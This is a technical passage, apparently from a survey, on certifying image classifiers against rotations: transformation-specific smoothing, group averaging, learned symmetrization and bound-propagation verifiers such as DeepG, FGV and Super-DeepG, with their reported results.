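M_S is a maximum over infinitely many angles, so sampling alone cannot establish it. Li and colleagues combine a finer grid of angles with a limit on how fast the distance can change. Write

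$$g_i(\alpha) = \|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2^2$$

for the squared distance to checkpoint i. Between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints they place n finer angles, endpoints included, which divide the gap into n − 1 steps of equal width w. For step j, let A_j be the average of the squared distance to checkpoint i at the two ends of the step, and B_j the same average for checkpoint i+1. If L limits the slope of both distance functions, the bound for the gap between the two checkpoints is

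$$M_i = \max_{j}\,\min\{A_j,\,B_j\} + L\,w.$$

Within a step, a function with slope at most L can exceed the average of its two end values by at most Lw/2, so adding Lw is more than enough. The square root of the largest M_i is an upper bound on M_S.

The slope limit also has an explicit formula:

$$L = \max_i \sum_{k}\sum_{r,s} 2\,d_{r,s}\; m_\Delta\; \bar m.$$

The sums run over colour channels k and pixels (r,s). The factor d_{r,s} is the pixel's distance from the image centre, which determines how fast its source point moves as the angle changes. The other two factors are the largest contrast between neighbouring pixels and the largest pixel value along that source point's path from one checkpoint to the next. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest centred circle, because otherwise a pixel could jump in value when the frame's edge passes over it, and no finite slope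 limit would hold.

The finer grid takes little compute because it requires only comparing images, not running the network. The bound doesn't depend on the network, so one can compute it once per image and reuse it. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 for rotations within ±10° combined with brightness changes of up to 10%, at a noise level of 0.05.

| Checkpoints (N) | Finer angles per gap (n) | Average bound on M_S | Certified accuracy (%) |
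|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 70.2 |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 42.0 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.2 |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.0 |

In the first row, neighbouring checkpoints are about 0.04° apart. Accuracy falls quickly in the lower rows because the theorem requires more agreement among noisy copies as the bound grows. Even without the brightness change, a bound of 0.131 requires about 99.6% agreement at every checkpoint. A bound of 0.322 is more than six times the noise level, and 10,000 noisy copies are too few to certify a radius that large, even if all of them agree.

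### Voting at each checkpoint

With the distance bound in hand, the algorithm works through the checkpoints in order:

1. Rotate the original image to the checkpoint's angle.
2. Add fresh noise to a batch of copies, run the network on them, and update the lower confidence bound on p_i.
3. If σΦ⁻¹(p_i) now exceeds the distance bound, go on to the next checkpoint.
4. If not, draw another batch, up to a limit of 10,000 copies.
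5. If the limit is reached without success, stop and issue no certificate for the image.

This saves time because easy checkpoints need few copies and the run ends as soon as one checkpoint fails. Easy checkpoints need few copies because the algorithm only has to show that the radius is large enough, not determine its size. The total failure probability is 0.1%, divided equally among the N confidence bounds.

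The published pseudocode weakens this accounting because it recomputes the confidence bound after every batch and stops at the first success. A bound designed to be computed once fails more often when it is computed repeatedly. Dividing each share again by the number of batches would fix this. On ImageNet, where a batch has 128 copies, that means dividing by 79, which should require only some extra samples.

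### The ImageNet result

Li and colleagues tested rotations within ±30° on 500 ImageNet test images of 224×224 pixels. They started from a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, that other researchers had already trained to withstand Gaussian noise, and trained it for two more epochs on noisy images with random rotations and brightness changes. The noise level has a large effect:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unchanged images (%) | Certified accuracy within ±30° (%) |
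|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.50 | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| 1.00 | 32.2 | 20.0 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same level of agreement but makes the images harder to recognize. The main result, in the middle row, is 30.4% certified accuracy, with up to 10,000 noisy copies per checkpoint and a stated failure probability of 0.1% per image. Certification took an average of 2,358 seconds (about 39 minutes) per image on one Tesla T4 graphics card.

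Under the strongest attack the researchers tried, the smoothed classifier was 37.8% accurate, so its true worst-case accuracy on these images is probably between 30.4% and 37.8%. An undefended network was 74.4% accurate on unchanged images and still 37.0% accurate under the strongest attack. On ImageNet, then, smoothing provided a proof but hardly any extra accuracy under attack, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 28 percentage points.

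On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for the same range of ±30° was 63.6%, and accuracy on unchanged images was 82.6%. An ordinary network reached 88.6% on unchanged images but only 21.4% under attack. The per-image version of DistSPT had reached a certified accuracy of 22% at this range. When Li and colleagues extended the range to ±60° without retraining, certified accuracy was still 37.4%.

### What the certificate applies to

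A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, as *Position* (2025) also notes. The underlying network may still change its prediction at some angle in the certified range, so deploying it alone to save time gives no guarantee. Every prediction in use therefore also needs a vote, with the same noise level and masking as in certification.

TSS needs the unrotated original image, because it computes the distances between that image's rotated versions. A certificate for a test photograph covers every version of it within ±30°, and certified accuracy over a test set estimates how often the same would hold for new photographs. If someone may already have tilted the image, only IndivSPT and the per-dataset DistSPT give a guarantee about the unseen original, and DistSPT does so only for the share of images that its bound covers.

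Smoothed classifiers may also abstain, returning no label, when the votes do not establish a majority with the required confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 randomly rotated copies are labeled "cat". At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on the true share is about 44%, so the classifier abstains. If 600 of 1,000 copies are labeled "cat", the lower bound rises to about 55%, and in the ideal case with σ = 30° this certifies a range of about 4° either way. More samples can therefore turn an abstention into an answer, unless the true share is at or below one half. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure.

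### Recent work on faster and tighter smoothing

The main practical obstacle is the number of network evaluations. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certifying one input typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. TSS repeats the pixel-noise vote at every checkpoint, so any improvement to ordinary smoothing could also help with rotation. A larger proven radius would allow wider gaps between checkpoints, and a faster vote would reduce the computation at each one.

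*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certified radius from the Lipschitz continuity of the classifier, which limits how fast its scores can change, and tightens the confidence intervals for the class probabilities. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. This made certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet almost ten times faster. Both papers deal with pixel noise. A rotation certificate built on the second would have to account for the error of the linear approximation at every checkpoint.

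*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) bases its noise on the training data instead of on fixed transformations. The method finds the 500 training images nearest to the input, computes the directions in which these images vary most, and adds more noise along those directions. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where similar images differ more. At a noise setting of 0.5, certified accuracy for detecting smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two figures refer to regions of different shape and size, so the gap does not measure robustness to any one change.

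This kind of certificate can't be converted into a range of angles. A rotated copy lies in the ellipsoid only if its difference from the original is a combination of the directions found in the neighbouring images, which isn't guaranteed. The proof also assumes that the noise stays fitted to the original image when the input changes. In practice, a classifier given a tilted photograph would look up that photograph's own neighbours and fit different noise, which the proof doesn't cover.

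## Can smoothing over a whole symmetry group give exact invariance?

Smoothing with normally distributed angles certifies a limited range of rotations. Drawing the angle uniformly from the full circle removes this limit, provided that rotations compose exactly. Every rotated copy of an input then gets the same vote, so the smoothed classifier is exactly invariant, whatever network it uses. But the label may still be wrong, and for continuous groups nobody can compute the vote exactly.

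### Why the uniform vote stays the same

Let f be the base network, and let g be a random element of the group. The vote share of class c is

$$P_c(x) = \Pr[f(gx) = c],$$

and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest share, with a fixed rule for ties.

Suppose an attacker rotates x by 70°. The vote then applies f to the original image rotated by β + 70°, where β is uniform between 0° and 360°. Adding 70° only shifts the angles around the circle, so the sum is also uniform. So f receives the same images with the same probabilities as before, and each class's share of the vote is unchanged.

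For other groups, the proof needs a distribution that stays the same when a fixed element h is combined with every draw. Mathematicians call it the Haar measure. Every compact group has exactly one such probability distribution. Compact groups include all finite groups and the rotations of the plane or of space, but not the group of all shifts. Write g′ = gh, which has the same distribution as g. Then

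$$P_c(hx) = \Pr[f(ghx)=c] = \Pr[f(g'x)=c] = P_c(x).$$

The certificate therefore covers the whole orbit. Unlike the certificate for normally distributed angles, it doesn't need a majority. No share changes, so 30% of the vote is enough if every other class has less.

### Finite groups need no sampling

In a finite group with |G| elements, each element has probability 1/|G|. One can run the network on all |G| transformed copies and count the labels, which gives an invariance guarantee with no failure probability. Suppose a network labels the four quarter turns of a photograph "cat", "cat", "dog" and "cat". If the photograph is first turned by 90°, the network gives the same labels in a different order, and "cat" still wins by three votes to one.

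The procedure is ordinary group averaging, usually applied to scores instead of labels:

$$M_G(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} M(gx).$$

Counting labels is the special case where M gives 1 to the predicted class and 0 to the rest. Replacing x by hx only reorders the sum, so its value stays the same. *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for a weighted version in the same way. The proof doesn't depend on the network's layers, so it holds even with the strides that break a G-CNN's guarantee. Averaging also works on pretrained networks. Basu and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply under random quarter turns, and averaging made it more robust to them.

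### Invariant but wrong

A base classifier might label a photograph correctly when it is within 60° of upright and give one particular wrong label at every other angle. The correct range covers 120°, a third of the circle, so in a uniform vote over all rotations the correct class gets one third of the vote and the wrong class gets two thirds, whatever the photograph's starting angle. The smoothed classifier is therefore exactly invariant but always wrong, even on upright photographs that the base classifier labeled correctly. Smoothing with normally distributed angles (σ = 30°) would instead have certified the correct label for turns of up to about 51° from upright.

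The outcome depends on how the errors are spread. If the wrong votes were split equally among four classes, each would get one sixth of the votes, and the correct class would win at every angle with one third. Averaging scores can also help if the network is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one scores 0.9 within 60° of upright and 0.4 elsewhere. Its average is about 0.57, so it wins.

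Basu and colleagues measured this kind of damage on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Averaging over a group that acts on the verbs reduced a trained network's validation accuracy from 99.1% to 62.5%. They attribute such losses to pretrained models producing good outputs for some transformed inputs and poor ones for others. Their remedy is to weight the copies:

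$$M_G^\lambda(x) = \frac{\sum_{g} \lambda(gx)\,M(gx)}{\sum_{g} \lambda(gx)}.$$

The weight λ depends only on the transformed copy, so replacing x by hx only reorders the terms in both sums, and invariance still holds. In the example above, a weight close to zero for photographs more than 60° from upright would make the classifier correct at every angle, if enough of the copies fell within 60°.

Putting all the weight on the copy with the most confident output restored SCAN validation accuracy to 98.4%. It also raised accuracy on the new verb combinations in the test set from 7.1% with equal weights to 75.2%. For image classifiers such as ResNet, the same rule did worse than equal averaging. A small network trained to supply the weights did better than both.

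*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) describes the trade-off in statistical terms. If the data are equally likely in every orientation, averaging a function over the orbit reduces its variance. If they are not, as with photographs that are mostly upright, averaging also introduces a bias, which may outweigh the reduction in variance.

### When the vote has to be sampled

The circle has infinitely many angles, so in practice a smoothed classifier samples n of them and counts the labels. The ideal vote over all angles is invariant, but two rotated copies of an input get different random samples and may get different answers. If the ideal vote splits 52% to 48% between two classes, a majority vote over 101 samples picks the 48% class about 34% of the time, so two copies would disagree about 45% of the time.

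The prediction rule that Cohen and colleagues designed for pixel noise limits such disagreements. It returns the leading class only if a statistical test rules out a tie with the runner-up, and otherwise abstains. The probability that it returns anything other than the ideal class is at most α. Since x and gx have the same ideal class, two different labels mean that at least one run returned a wrong one. Therefore

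$$\Pr[\text{both copies get labels, and the labels differ}] \le 2\alpha.$$

With α = 0.001, that is at most 0.2%. In the 52–48 example with 101 draws, the rule abstains more than 99% of the time. The bound still allows the rule to label one copy and abstain on the other.

An attacker may submit many rotated copies and keep the one that fails. For k copies, the probability that any of them gets a label other than the ideal one is at most kα. At α = 0.001 and k = 100, this bound is 10%. To keep it at 0.1% over a thousand submissions, α has to be one in a million. Easy images need few draws at this level, since 21 unanimous votes pass the test, but close votes need many more. On ImageNet with pixel noise and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues found abstention rates of 12% with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

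### Why a subset of the group is not enough

Choosing a set of angles once and using it for every image removes the randomness and makes the answers repeatable, but not invariant in general. For example, a score might be +1 for an upright image, −1 after a quarter turn, +1 after a half turn and −1 after three quarter turns. Its average over 0° and 180° is +1 for the upright image and −1 for the image turned by 90°. The average over all four turns is 0 for both.

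Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) prove a general version for finite groups in *Data Augmentation*. They consider a space of functions that contains every basic pattern in which a function can vary under the group (formally, every irreducible representation). If averaging over a set S makes every function in this space exactly invariant, S must contain each group element equally often, so if S has no repeated elements, it is the whole group.

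A simple case shows why. Suppose all transformed copies of x are different, and take a function that is 1 at x and 0 at the other copies. Its average over S is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g\in S} f(g^{-1}hx) = \frac{\text{number of times } h \text{ occurs in } S}{|S|}$$

at the copy hx. Invariance requires this to be the same for every h, so every element must occur equally often. The full proof uses Fourier analysis on the group and doesn't need such an extreme function.

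The theorem also applies to data augmentation, where the training set contains transformed copies of each example, if the estimator is linear in the training data. Augmenting with S is then equivalent to averaging the fitted function over S. Neural networks are not linear in this sense, so the theorem does not rule out a trained network that happens to be invariant. It also doesn't apply to G-CNNs, which restrict the functions the network can represent. If the function space lacks some of the patterns, a smaller set, possibly with unequal weights, can be enough.

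Partial augmentation does much better at the different goal of learning accurately from limited data. Let r be the dimension of the function space, r_inv the dimension of its invariant part, and n the number of training examples. If the target is invariant and the elements of S are random, Tahmasebi and colleagues bound the expected squared error by

$$C\left(\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r}{n|S|}\right),$$

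where C does not depend on the group's size. Without augmentation the error is of order r/n. With the full group it is of order r_inv/n, which is the minimax rate, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate over the invariant functions in the space. About r/r_inv random transformations already reach this rate. With r = 1,000 and r_inv = 50, that is about 20, even if the group is infinite. Reusing one random set for all target functions requires only a logarithmic factor more.

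Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, find a similar gap for averaging a given function. Under their conditions, the number of transformations needed is proportional to the size of the group for exact symmetry, but only to its logarithm for approximate symmetry. In their example with a group of 100 planar rotations, the average over 5 random rotations looks nearly symmetric.

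Neither positive result provides a certificate, because both measure squared error averaged over inputs. Even the stricter of Tahmasebi and Weber's two definitions, which must hold for every group element, uses this average. Rotating a particular photograph near a decision boundary can still change its label.

### Shifts, scalings and pixels

No uniform probability distribution exists over all shifts of the plane. Under such a distribution, a horizontal shift between 0 and 1 pixels would be as likely as one between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, and so on in both directions. The probabilities of these intervals must add up to 1, but their total would be infinite if each had the same positive probability and zero if each had probability zero. The same argument applies to scalings, where scale factors from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 would all have to be equally likely.

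There are ways around this for shifts. Shifts that wrap around at the edges of a finite grid form a finite group, but a 224×224 image has 50,176 of them, and wrapping moves content from one edge to the opposite one. For point clouds and particles, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues subtract the average position, which removes any shift exactly, and then average over rotations only (*Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance*, 2023).

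On images, interpolation error breaks the proof for rotation too. If the received image has been turned by γ, let ρ be the share of random angles β at which the network labels T_β(T_γ(x)) and T_{β+γ}(x) differently. Each such angle can take one vote from the leading class and give it to the runner-up. The winner is therefore certain to stay the same only if

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\rho,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest shares for the original image. With shares of 60% and 30%, the vote tolerates label changes at just under 15% of the angles. A certificate for the full circle needs a bound on ρ that holds for every γ, which requires something like the nested pixel-noise vote of Fischer and colleagues. Quarter turns need no interpolation, so the vote is exactly invariant to them, before sampling error.

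### Learning which transformations to sample

Uniform sampling requires the base network to cope with every orientation. Kim and colleagues let a second, smaller network choose a distribution p(g|x) that depends on the input, and train both networks together. For a classifier, the output is the average of f(g⁻¹x) over this distribution. It is invariant for any base network f if, for every element h,

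$$p(hg \mid hx) = p(g \mid x).$$

If the input turns by 40°, for example, the distribution over angles must also turn by 40°. This condition is enough for exact invariance. When x is replaced by hx, a draw from the new distribution has the form hg, with g drawn from the old one, so the base network receives (hg)⁻¹hx = g⁻¹x. These are the same inputs as before, with the same probabilities.

The uniform distribution meets this condition because rotating it leaves it unchanged. So does canonicalization, which puts all the probability on a single pose. A learned distribution can lie anywhere between these extremes. In the 60° example, it could concentrate on rotations that bring the photograph close to upright, where the base classifier is correct.

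The smaller network satisfies the condition by being equivariant and taking random noise as a second input. For rotations, it outputs a matrix, which Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization turns into a valid rotation. On pixels, however, the smaller network has the same trouble with angles between quarter turns as any other equivariant network.

Kim and colleagues compared the three ways of choosing transformations, with the same type of base network for each task:

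| Task | Uniform | One learned pose | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying graphs of up to 64 nodes (accuracy) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Predicting the positions of five charged particles (squared error) | 0.00414 | 0.00508 | 0.00401 |
| Finding a pattern in graphs of 44–188 nodes (accuracy) | 84.64% | 86.53% | 86.65% |

The graph tasks involve reordering nodes, and the particle task combines reordering with movements in space. Kim and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling failed on the first task because 64 nodes have 64! possible orders, whereas five particles have only 120. A learned distribution also needs fewer samples. On the pattern task, cutting the samples from ten to one lowered its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for uniform sampling. The invariance is still exact only in expectation, so a guarantee about sampled answers would need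 a confidence calculation like the one above.

In *Learning Symmetrization for Equivariance with Orbit Distance Minimization*, Nguyen, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on randomly rotated MNIST digits. The table gives test errors.

| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 4.90 |
| Ordinary CNN, trained on rotated copies | 3.30 |
| G-CNN, 4 orientations | 2.36 |
| G-CNN, 64 orientations | 2.28 |
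| CNN with one learned pose | 2.32 |
| CNN with learned distribution | 2.21 |
| CNN with learned distribution, orbit distance | 2.37 |

The last five results are too close to rank, given standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.35 points, so an ordinary CNN with learned symmetrization performed about as well as a G-CNN on this task. These are average errors on rotated digits, and Nguyen and colleagues did not search for the worst angle.

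The orbit distance in the last row replaces Gram–Schmidt, because many groups have no such ready-made procedure. The smaller network may output any matrix H, and a penalty during training pushes H towards the group. For planar rotations, the penalty measures how far HᵀH is from the identity matrix and how far the determinant of H is from 1, so it is zero only if H is a rotation.

This extends the method to the Lorentz group of special relativity, which is not compact and so has no uniform distribution to sample from. On a particle-scattering task with this symmetry, the squared error was 0.0089, compared with 0.0910 for training on transformed copies and 0.0017 for a network designed to be invariant. Training makes the penalty small but does not guarantee that it reaches zero. If H is not exactly a group element, the invariance is approximate even before sampling, and a certificate would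 also have to bound that error.

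## How does bound propagation verify every angle in a range?

Unlike smoothing, bound propagation leaves the network unchanged and needs no random sampling, so using the certified network takes no extra computation (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022, *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*).

Bound propagation first encloses all rotated versions of the image in a simple set, such as one defined by a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. It then passes this set through the network and checks that the correct class's score stays above every other score. The set also contains images that no rotation produces, and the proof fails if the network mislabels any of them. Verifiers therefore differ mainly in how tightly they enclose the rotated images and how long this takes.

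### Constant and linear bounds on one pixel

Suppose a pixel's value rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as the image turns from 0° to 2°, along the curve

$$p(\theta) = 0.2 + 0.1\,\theta^2,$$

with θ in degrees. The best constant bounds are 0.2 and 0.6, so they are 0.4 apart at every angle. Two sloping lines fit much more closely:

$$0.1 + 0.2\,\theta \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta.$$

The lines are only 0.1 apart. Splitting the range in half quarters the gap between them but only halves the average gap between the constant bounds. With separate bounds for 0° to 1° and 1° to 2°, the lines are 0.025 apart in both halves, while the constant bounds are 0.1 and 0.3 apart, or 0.2 on average.

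Lines also preserve the link between pixels. Suppose two pixels both follow the curve above, and the network's margin for the correct class is

$$m = 0.3 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1 - p_2).$$

The two pixels are always equal, so the true margin is 0.3. Constant bounds allow p₁ to be 0.6 while p₂ is 0.2, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.5 and the proof fails. With linear bounds, p₁ is at most 0.2 + 0.2θ and p₂ is at least 0.1 + 0.2θ. The θ terms cancel, so p₁ − p₂ is at most 0.1. The margin is then at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

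### How DeepG finds the lines

A real pixel's value follows a more complicated, piecewise smooth curve. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues built, treats rotation and interpolation as a single function of the angle. For each pixel, it finds a lower line as follows and an upper line the same way with the signs reversed.

1. **Fit a line to samples.** DeepG computes the pixel's value at N sampled angles. A linear programme then finds the line aθ + b that lies as close as possible below the samples:

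$$\min_{a,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(p(\theta_i) - a\theta_i - b\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad a\theta_i + b \le p(\theta_i) \text{ for all } i.$$

For the curve above, samples at 0°, 0.5°, 1.5° and 2° give the line 0.125 + 0.2θ. This is not yet a valid lower bound, because at 1° the line's value is 0.325, which is above the pixel's value of 0.3.

2. **Limit how fast the residual can change.** The residual r(θ) is the pixel's value minus the line. In the example its slope is 0.2θ − 0.2, which never exceeds L = 0.2 per degree in size. Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant. For real pixels, DeepG computes an upper bound on the slope by automatic differentiation, with intervals in place of numbers.

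3. **Shift the line.** On a piece of the range with midpoint c and width w, the residual cannot fall below r(c) − Lw/2. If we cut the 2° into 40 equal pieces, the lowest midpoint value is about −0.025 and the allowance Lw/2 is 0.005. The residual is therefore never below −0.03, and lowering the line by 0.03 gives the valid bound 0.095 + 0.2θ. This is almost as good as the best line, 0.1 + 0.2θ.

In the third step, DeepG repeatedly splits the piece of the range with the worst bound, rather than cutting the range evenly, until the bound is within a chosen tolerance ε of the largest violation found. In the paper's example, five sampled angles between 0° and 45° give the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, with φ in radians. The search finds a violation of 0.08, and with ε = 0.02 the line moves down to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

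The whole procedure runs separately on short intervals of the full range. A range of ±10° may be split into twenty 1° intervals, and the image is certified only if the proof succeeds on all twenty.

Balunović and colleagues prove that the lines approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows and ε shrinks. In practice, a modest number of samples is enough. For rotations within ±2° combined with scaling within ±5%, the method certified 96.5% of images with 100 samples and ε = 0.01, and computing the bounds took 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and ε = 0.00001, it certified 98.2%, and computing the bounds took 46.1 seconds.

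### Carrying the lines through the network

A weighted sum of lines is again a line, so these sums cause no difficulty. A ReLU does, because its graph has a bend at zero. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier replaces the ReLU with two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is at 0.5 when z = 0, although the ReLU outputs 0 there. Neurons whose input stays on one side of zero add no such slack. The verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer to get a lower bound on the final margin that is linear in the angle, such as 0.3 − 0.1θ. Because a line is lowest at one end of its interval, this bound is at least 0.1 everywhere from 0° to 2°, so that rival's score cannot exceed the class's score at any angle in the range.

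At this stage, verifiers usually enclose the values that reach a ReLU layer in a larger set, often a box, and then approximate the ReLU by lines over that set. Each step adds slack to the bounds, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) treats the two sources separately. Its method removes the slack from the first step by keeping the exact image of the previous set under the layer's weighted sums.

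### What DeepG certified

Balunović and colleagues ran the same verifier, DeepPoly, with constant bounds and with DeepG's linear bounds. The linear bounds raised the share of correctly classified images that DeepPoly certified from 28.4% to 87.8% for rotations within ±10° on CIFAR-10, and from 7.1% to 87.8% for rotations within ±30° on MNIST. With the linear bounds, DeepPoly certified 65 of the 74 CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, out of 100 tested, and 86 of 98 on MNIST.

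On CIFAR-10, 100 random rotations per image fooled the network on eight of the nine images without a certificate. Only one image remained undecided, so better bounds could have certified at most one more. On MNIST, random rotations fooled the network on none of the twelve digits without a certificate, so all twelve remained undecided.

On larger networks, the second stage takes most of the time. For a residual network with 312,000 neurons and rotations within ±2°, computing DeepG's lines took about 25 seconds per image, and running the verifier took 528. The verifier certified 91.1% of images with these lines, compared with 1.3% with constant bounds.

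How many images can be certified also depends on how the network was trained. Balunović and colleagues compared training methods on MNIST digits shifted by up to 2 pixels. After training on randomly shifted digits, random attacks succeeded on 4% of images, but DeepG certified only 46.5%. Adding training against pixel noise raised the certified share to 77%. They explain that the extra images in the enclosing set differ from real shifted ones by something like pixel noise, so the network has to tolerate noise before the proof can succeed.

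### Rotation as extra layers

Semantify-NN, the verifier of Mohapatra and colleagues, uses existing software that certifies robustness to pixel noise. It adds layers in front of the network that rotate a fixed image, so the combined network takes the angle as its input. All angles within δ of zero form a one-dimensional norm ball, which any pixel-noise verifier can handle if it has linear bounds for the functions in the new layers.

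This is convenient but loses precision, because the verifier bounds each sine, cosine, product and maximum separately and the slack in these bounds accumulates. For scaling within ±4%, Balunović and colleagues certified 23% of images with this kind of step-by-step linear bound and 75% with DeepG, which computes linear bounds on the whole transformation. Mohapatra and colleagues reduced the slack by splitting the parameter range, which enlarged their certified ranges by 100–300%.

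### Interval bounds and certified geometric training

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach to DeepG. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) uses constant bounds for both stages and makes up for the looseness of these bounds by splitting the range into very many tiny intervals.

FGV is fast because the source points and interpolation weights depend only on the angle interval and the image size, so it computes them once on a graphics card and reuses them for every image. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, so it stores only the nonzero ones.

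This makes the verifier fast enough to run at every step of training. In certified geometric training (CGT), each step draws a random angle θ and a small interval around it, and minimizes

$$\kappa\,\ell\bigl(f(x(\theta)),y\bigr) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\bigl(\hat f(x([\theta-\nu,\theta+\nu])),y\bigr).$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, and ν is half the interval's width. The worst-case scores f̂ combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all others. The first term trains the network to label rotated images correctly, the second trains it to have a provable margin, and κ sets their relative weight. Because the angle changes from step to step, training covers the whole range over time.

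For MNIST rotations within ±30°, the CGT network's certified accuracy was 94.2% over all 10,000 test images, and its accuracy on unrotated images was 99.1%. FGV took 0.00045 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 rotations within ±10°, certified accuracy was 63.2% and ordinary accuracy was 80.5%. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images used for DeepG, certified accuracy was 65%, the same as DeepG's result for its own network.

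Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image, and bounded its output for rotations within ±2°. The average gap between the bounds was 180° with ordinary training, too wide to be informative, and 5.43° with CGT. CGT also reduced the mean error on unrotated images from 6.07° to 5.36°, although ordinary training with dropout, a standard protection against overfitting, reduced it further, to 4.85°.

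### Bent lines and exact solving

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces PWL, a method that makes the enclosing set tighter than DeepG's. PWL's lower bound for a pixel is the highest of several lines, and its upper bound is the lowest of several lines. The experiments use two lines for each bound.

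For the pixel above, combining the lower bounds 0.175 + 0.1θ and −0.025 + 0.3θ would reduce the average gap between the upper and lower bounds from 0.1 to 0.075. The upper bound does not improve, because the set has to remain convex and the straight line between the curve's ends is already the tightest upper bound that convexity allows. Splitting the range at 1° reduces the average gap further, to 0.025, but requires a second run of the verifier.

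That run takes a lot of computation in PWL because the second stage uses VENUS, a mixed-integer solver that can treat each ReLU exactly by trying both sides of its bend. Given enough time, VENUS either proves the property for the enclosing set or finds an input in the set that violates it. Batten and colleagues therefore prefer to split as little as possible. When they verified MNIST rotations within ±10° on a small convolutional network without any splitting, they certified 20% of images with single lines and 48% with bent ones.

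The gain was smaller on MNIST when the ±30° range was split into ten intervals. PWL certified 92.9% of correctly classified images, taking 28.3 seconds per image on a CPU, while DeepG certified 87.8%. Single lines with VENUS reached 90.8%, so more of the improvement over DeepG came from the second stage, which also used the fact that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, than from the bent lines.

### DeepG without a solver

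Super-DeepG, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues released in April 2026, keeps DeepG's straight lines but computes them without a linear-programming solver. The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise one could raise it and bring it closer to all of them. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the touching point. For a line through the sample at θ_p, the slope a has to satisfy

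$$\max_{\theta_k<\theta_p}\frac{p(\theta_p)-p(\theta_k)}{\theta_p-\theta_k} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min_{\theta_k>\theta_p}\frac{p(\theta_p)-p(\theta_k)}{\theta_p-\theta_k}.$$

The best slope is the largest allowed one if the touching point lies to the left of the average sampled angle, and the smallest allowed one if it lies to the right. The paper's printed formula reverses these two cases, which would make the bounds looser but still valid, because the later shift corrects any line. In the example, a line through the sample at 0.5° may have a slope between 0.05 and 0.2. The average angle is 1°, so the best slope is 0.2, which gives the same line as the linear programme.

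Super-DeepG also replaces DeepG's repeated splitting in the third step with a fixed number N of equal pieces, where

$$N \ge \frac{L\,|b-a|}{2\varepsilon}$$

for an angle interval [a,b]. With L = 0.2, a range of 2° and ε = 0.005, this gives the 40 pieces used above. Both steps now consist of simple formulas, which a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10 rotations within ±10°. Networks marked "standard robust" were trained on rotated images and against pixel noise, but without certified training.

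| Verifier | Network | Interval width | Test images | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | Standard robust | 1° | 100 | 74 | 65 | 2,390 |
| Super-DeepG | Standard robust | 1° | 100 | 74 | 65 | 7.58 |
| Super-DeepG, 10 samples | Standard robust | 1° | 100 | 74 | 65 | 1.90 |
| FGV | Standard robust | 0.00002° | 100 | 74 | 23 | 44.4 |
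| FGV | CGT | 0.0002° | 10,000 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 1.04 |
| Super-DeepG | CGT | 0.0125° | 10,000 | 80.5 | 63.1 | 0.97 |

Super-DeepG ran 315 times faster than DeepG, but only part of this speedup comes from the new formulas. Super-DeepG ran on a Tesla V100 graphics card, while DeepG ran on an older CPU inside a software container. Yang and colleagues had timed DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same range on a newer machine. Compared with that time, Super-DeepG is about 10 times faster, or 41 times with ten samples.

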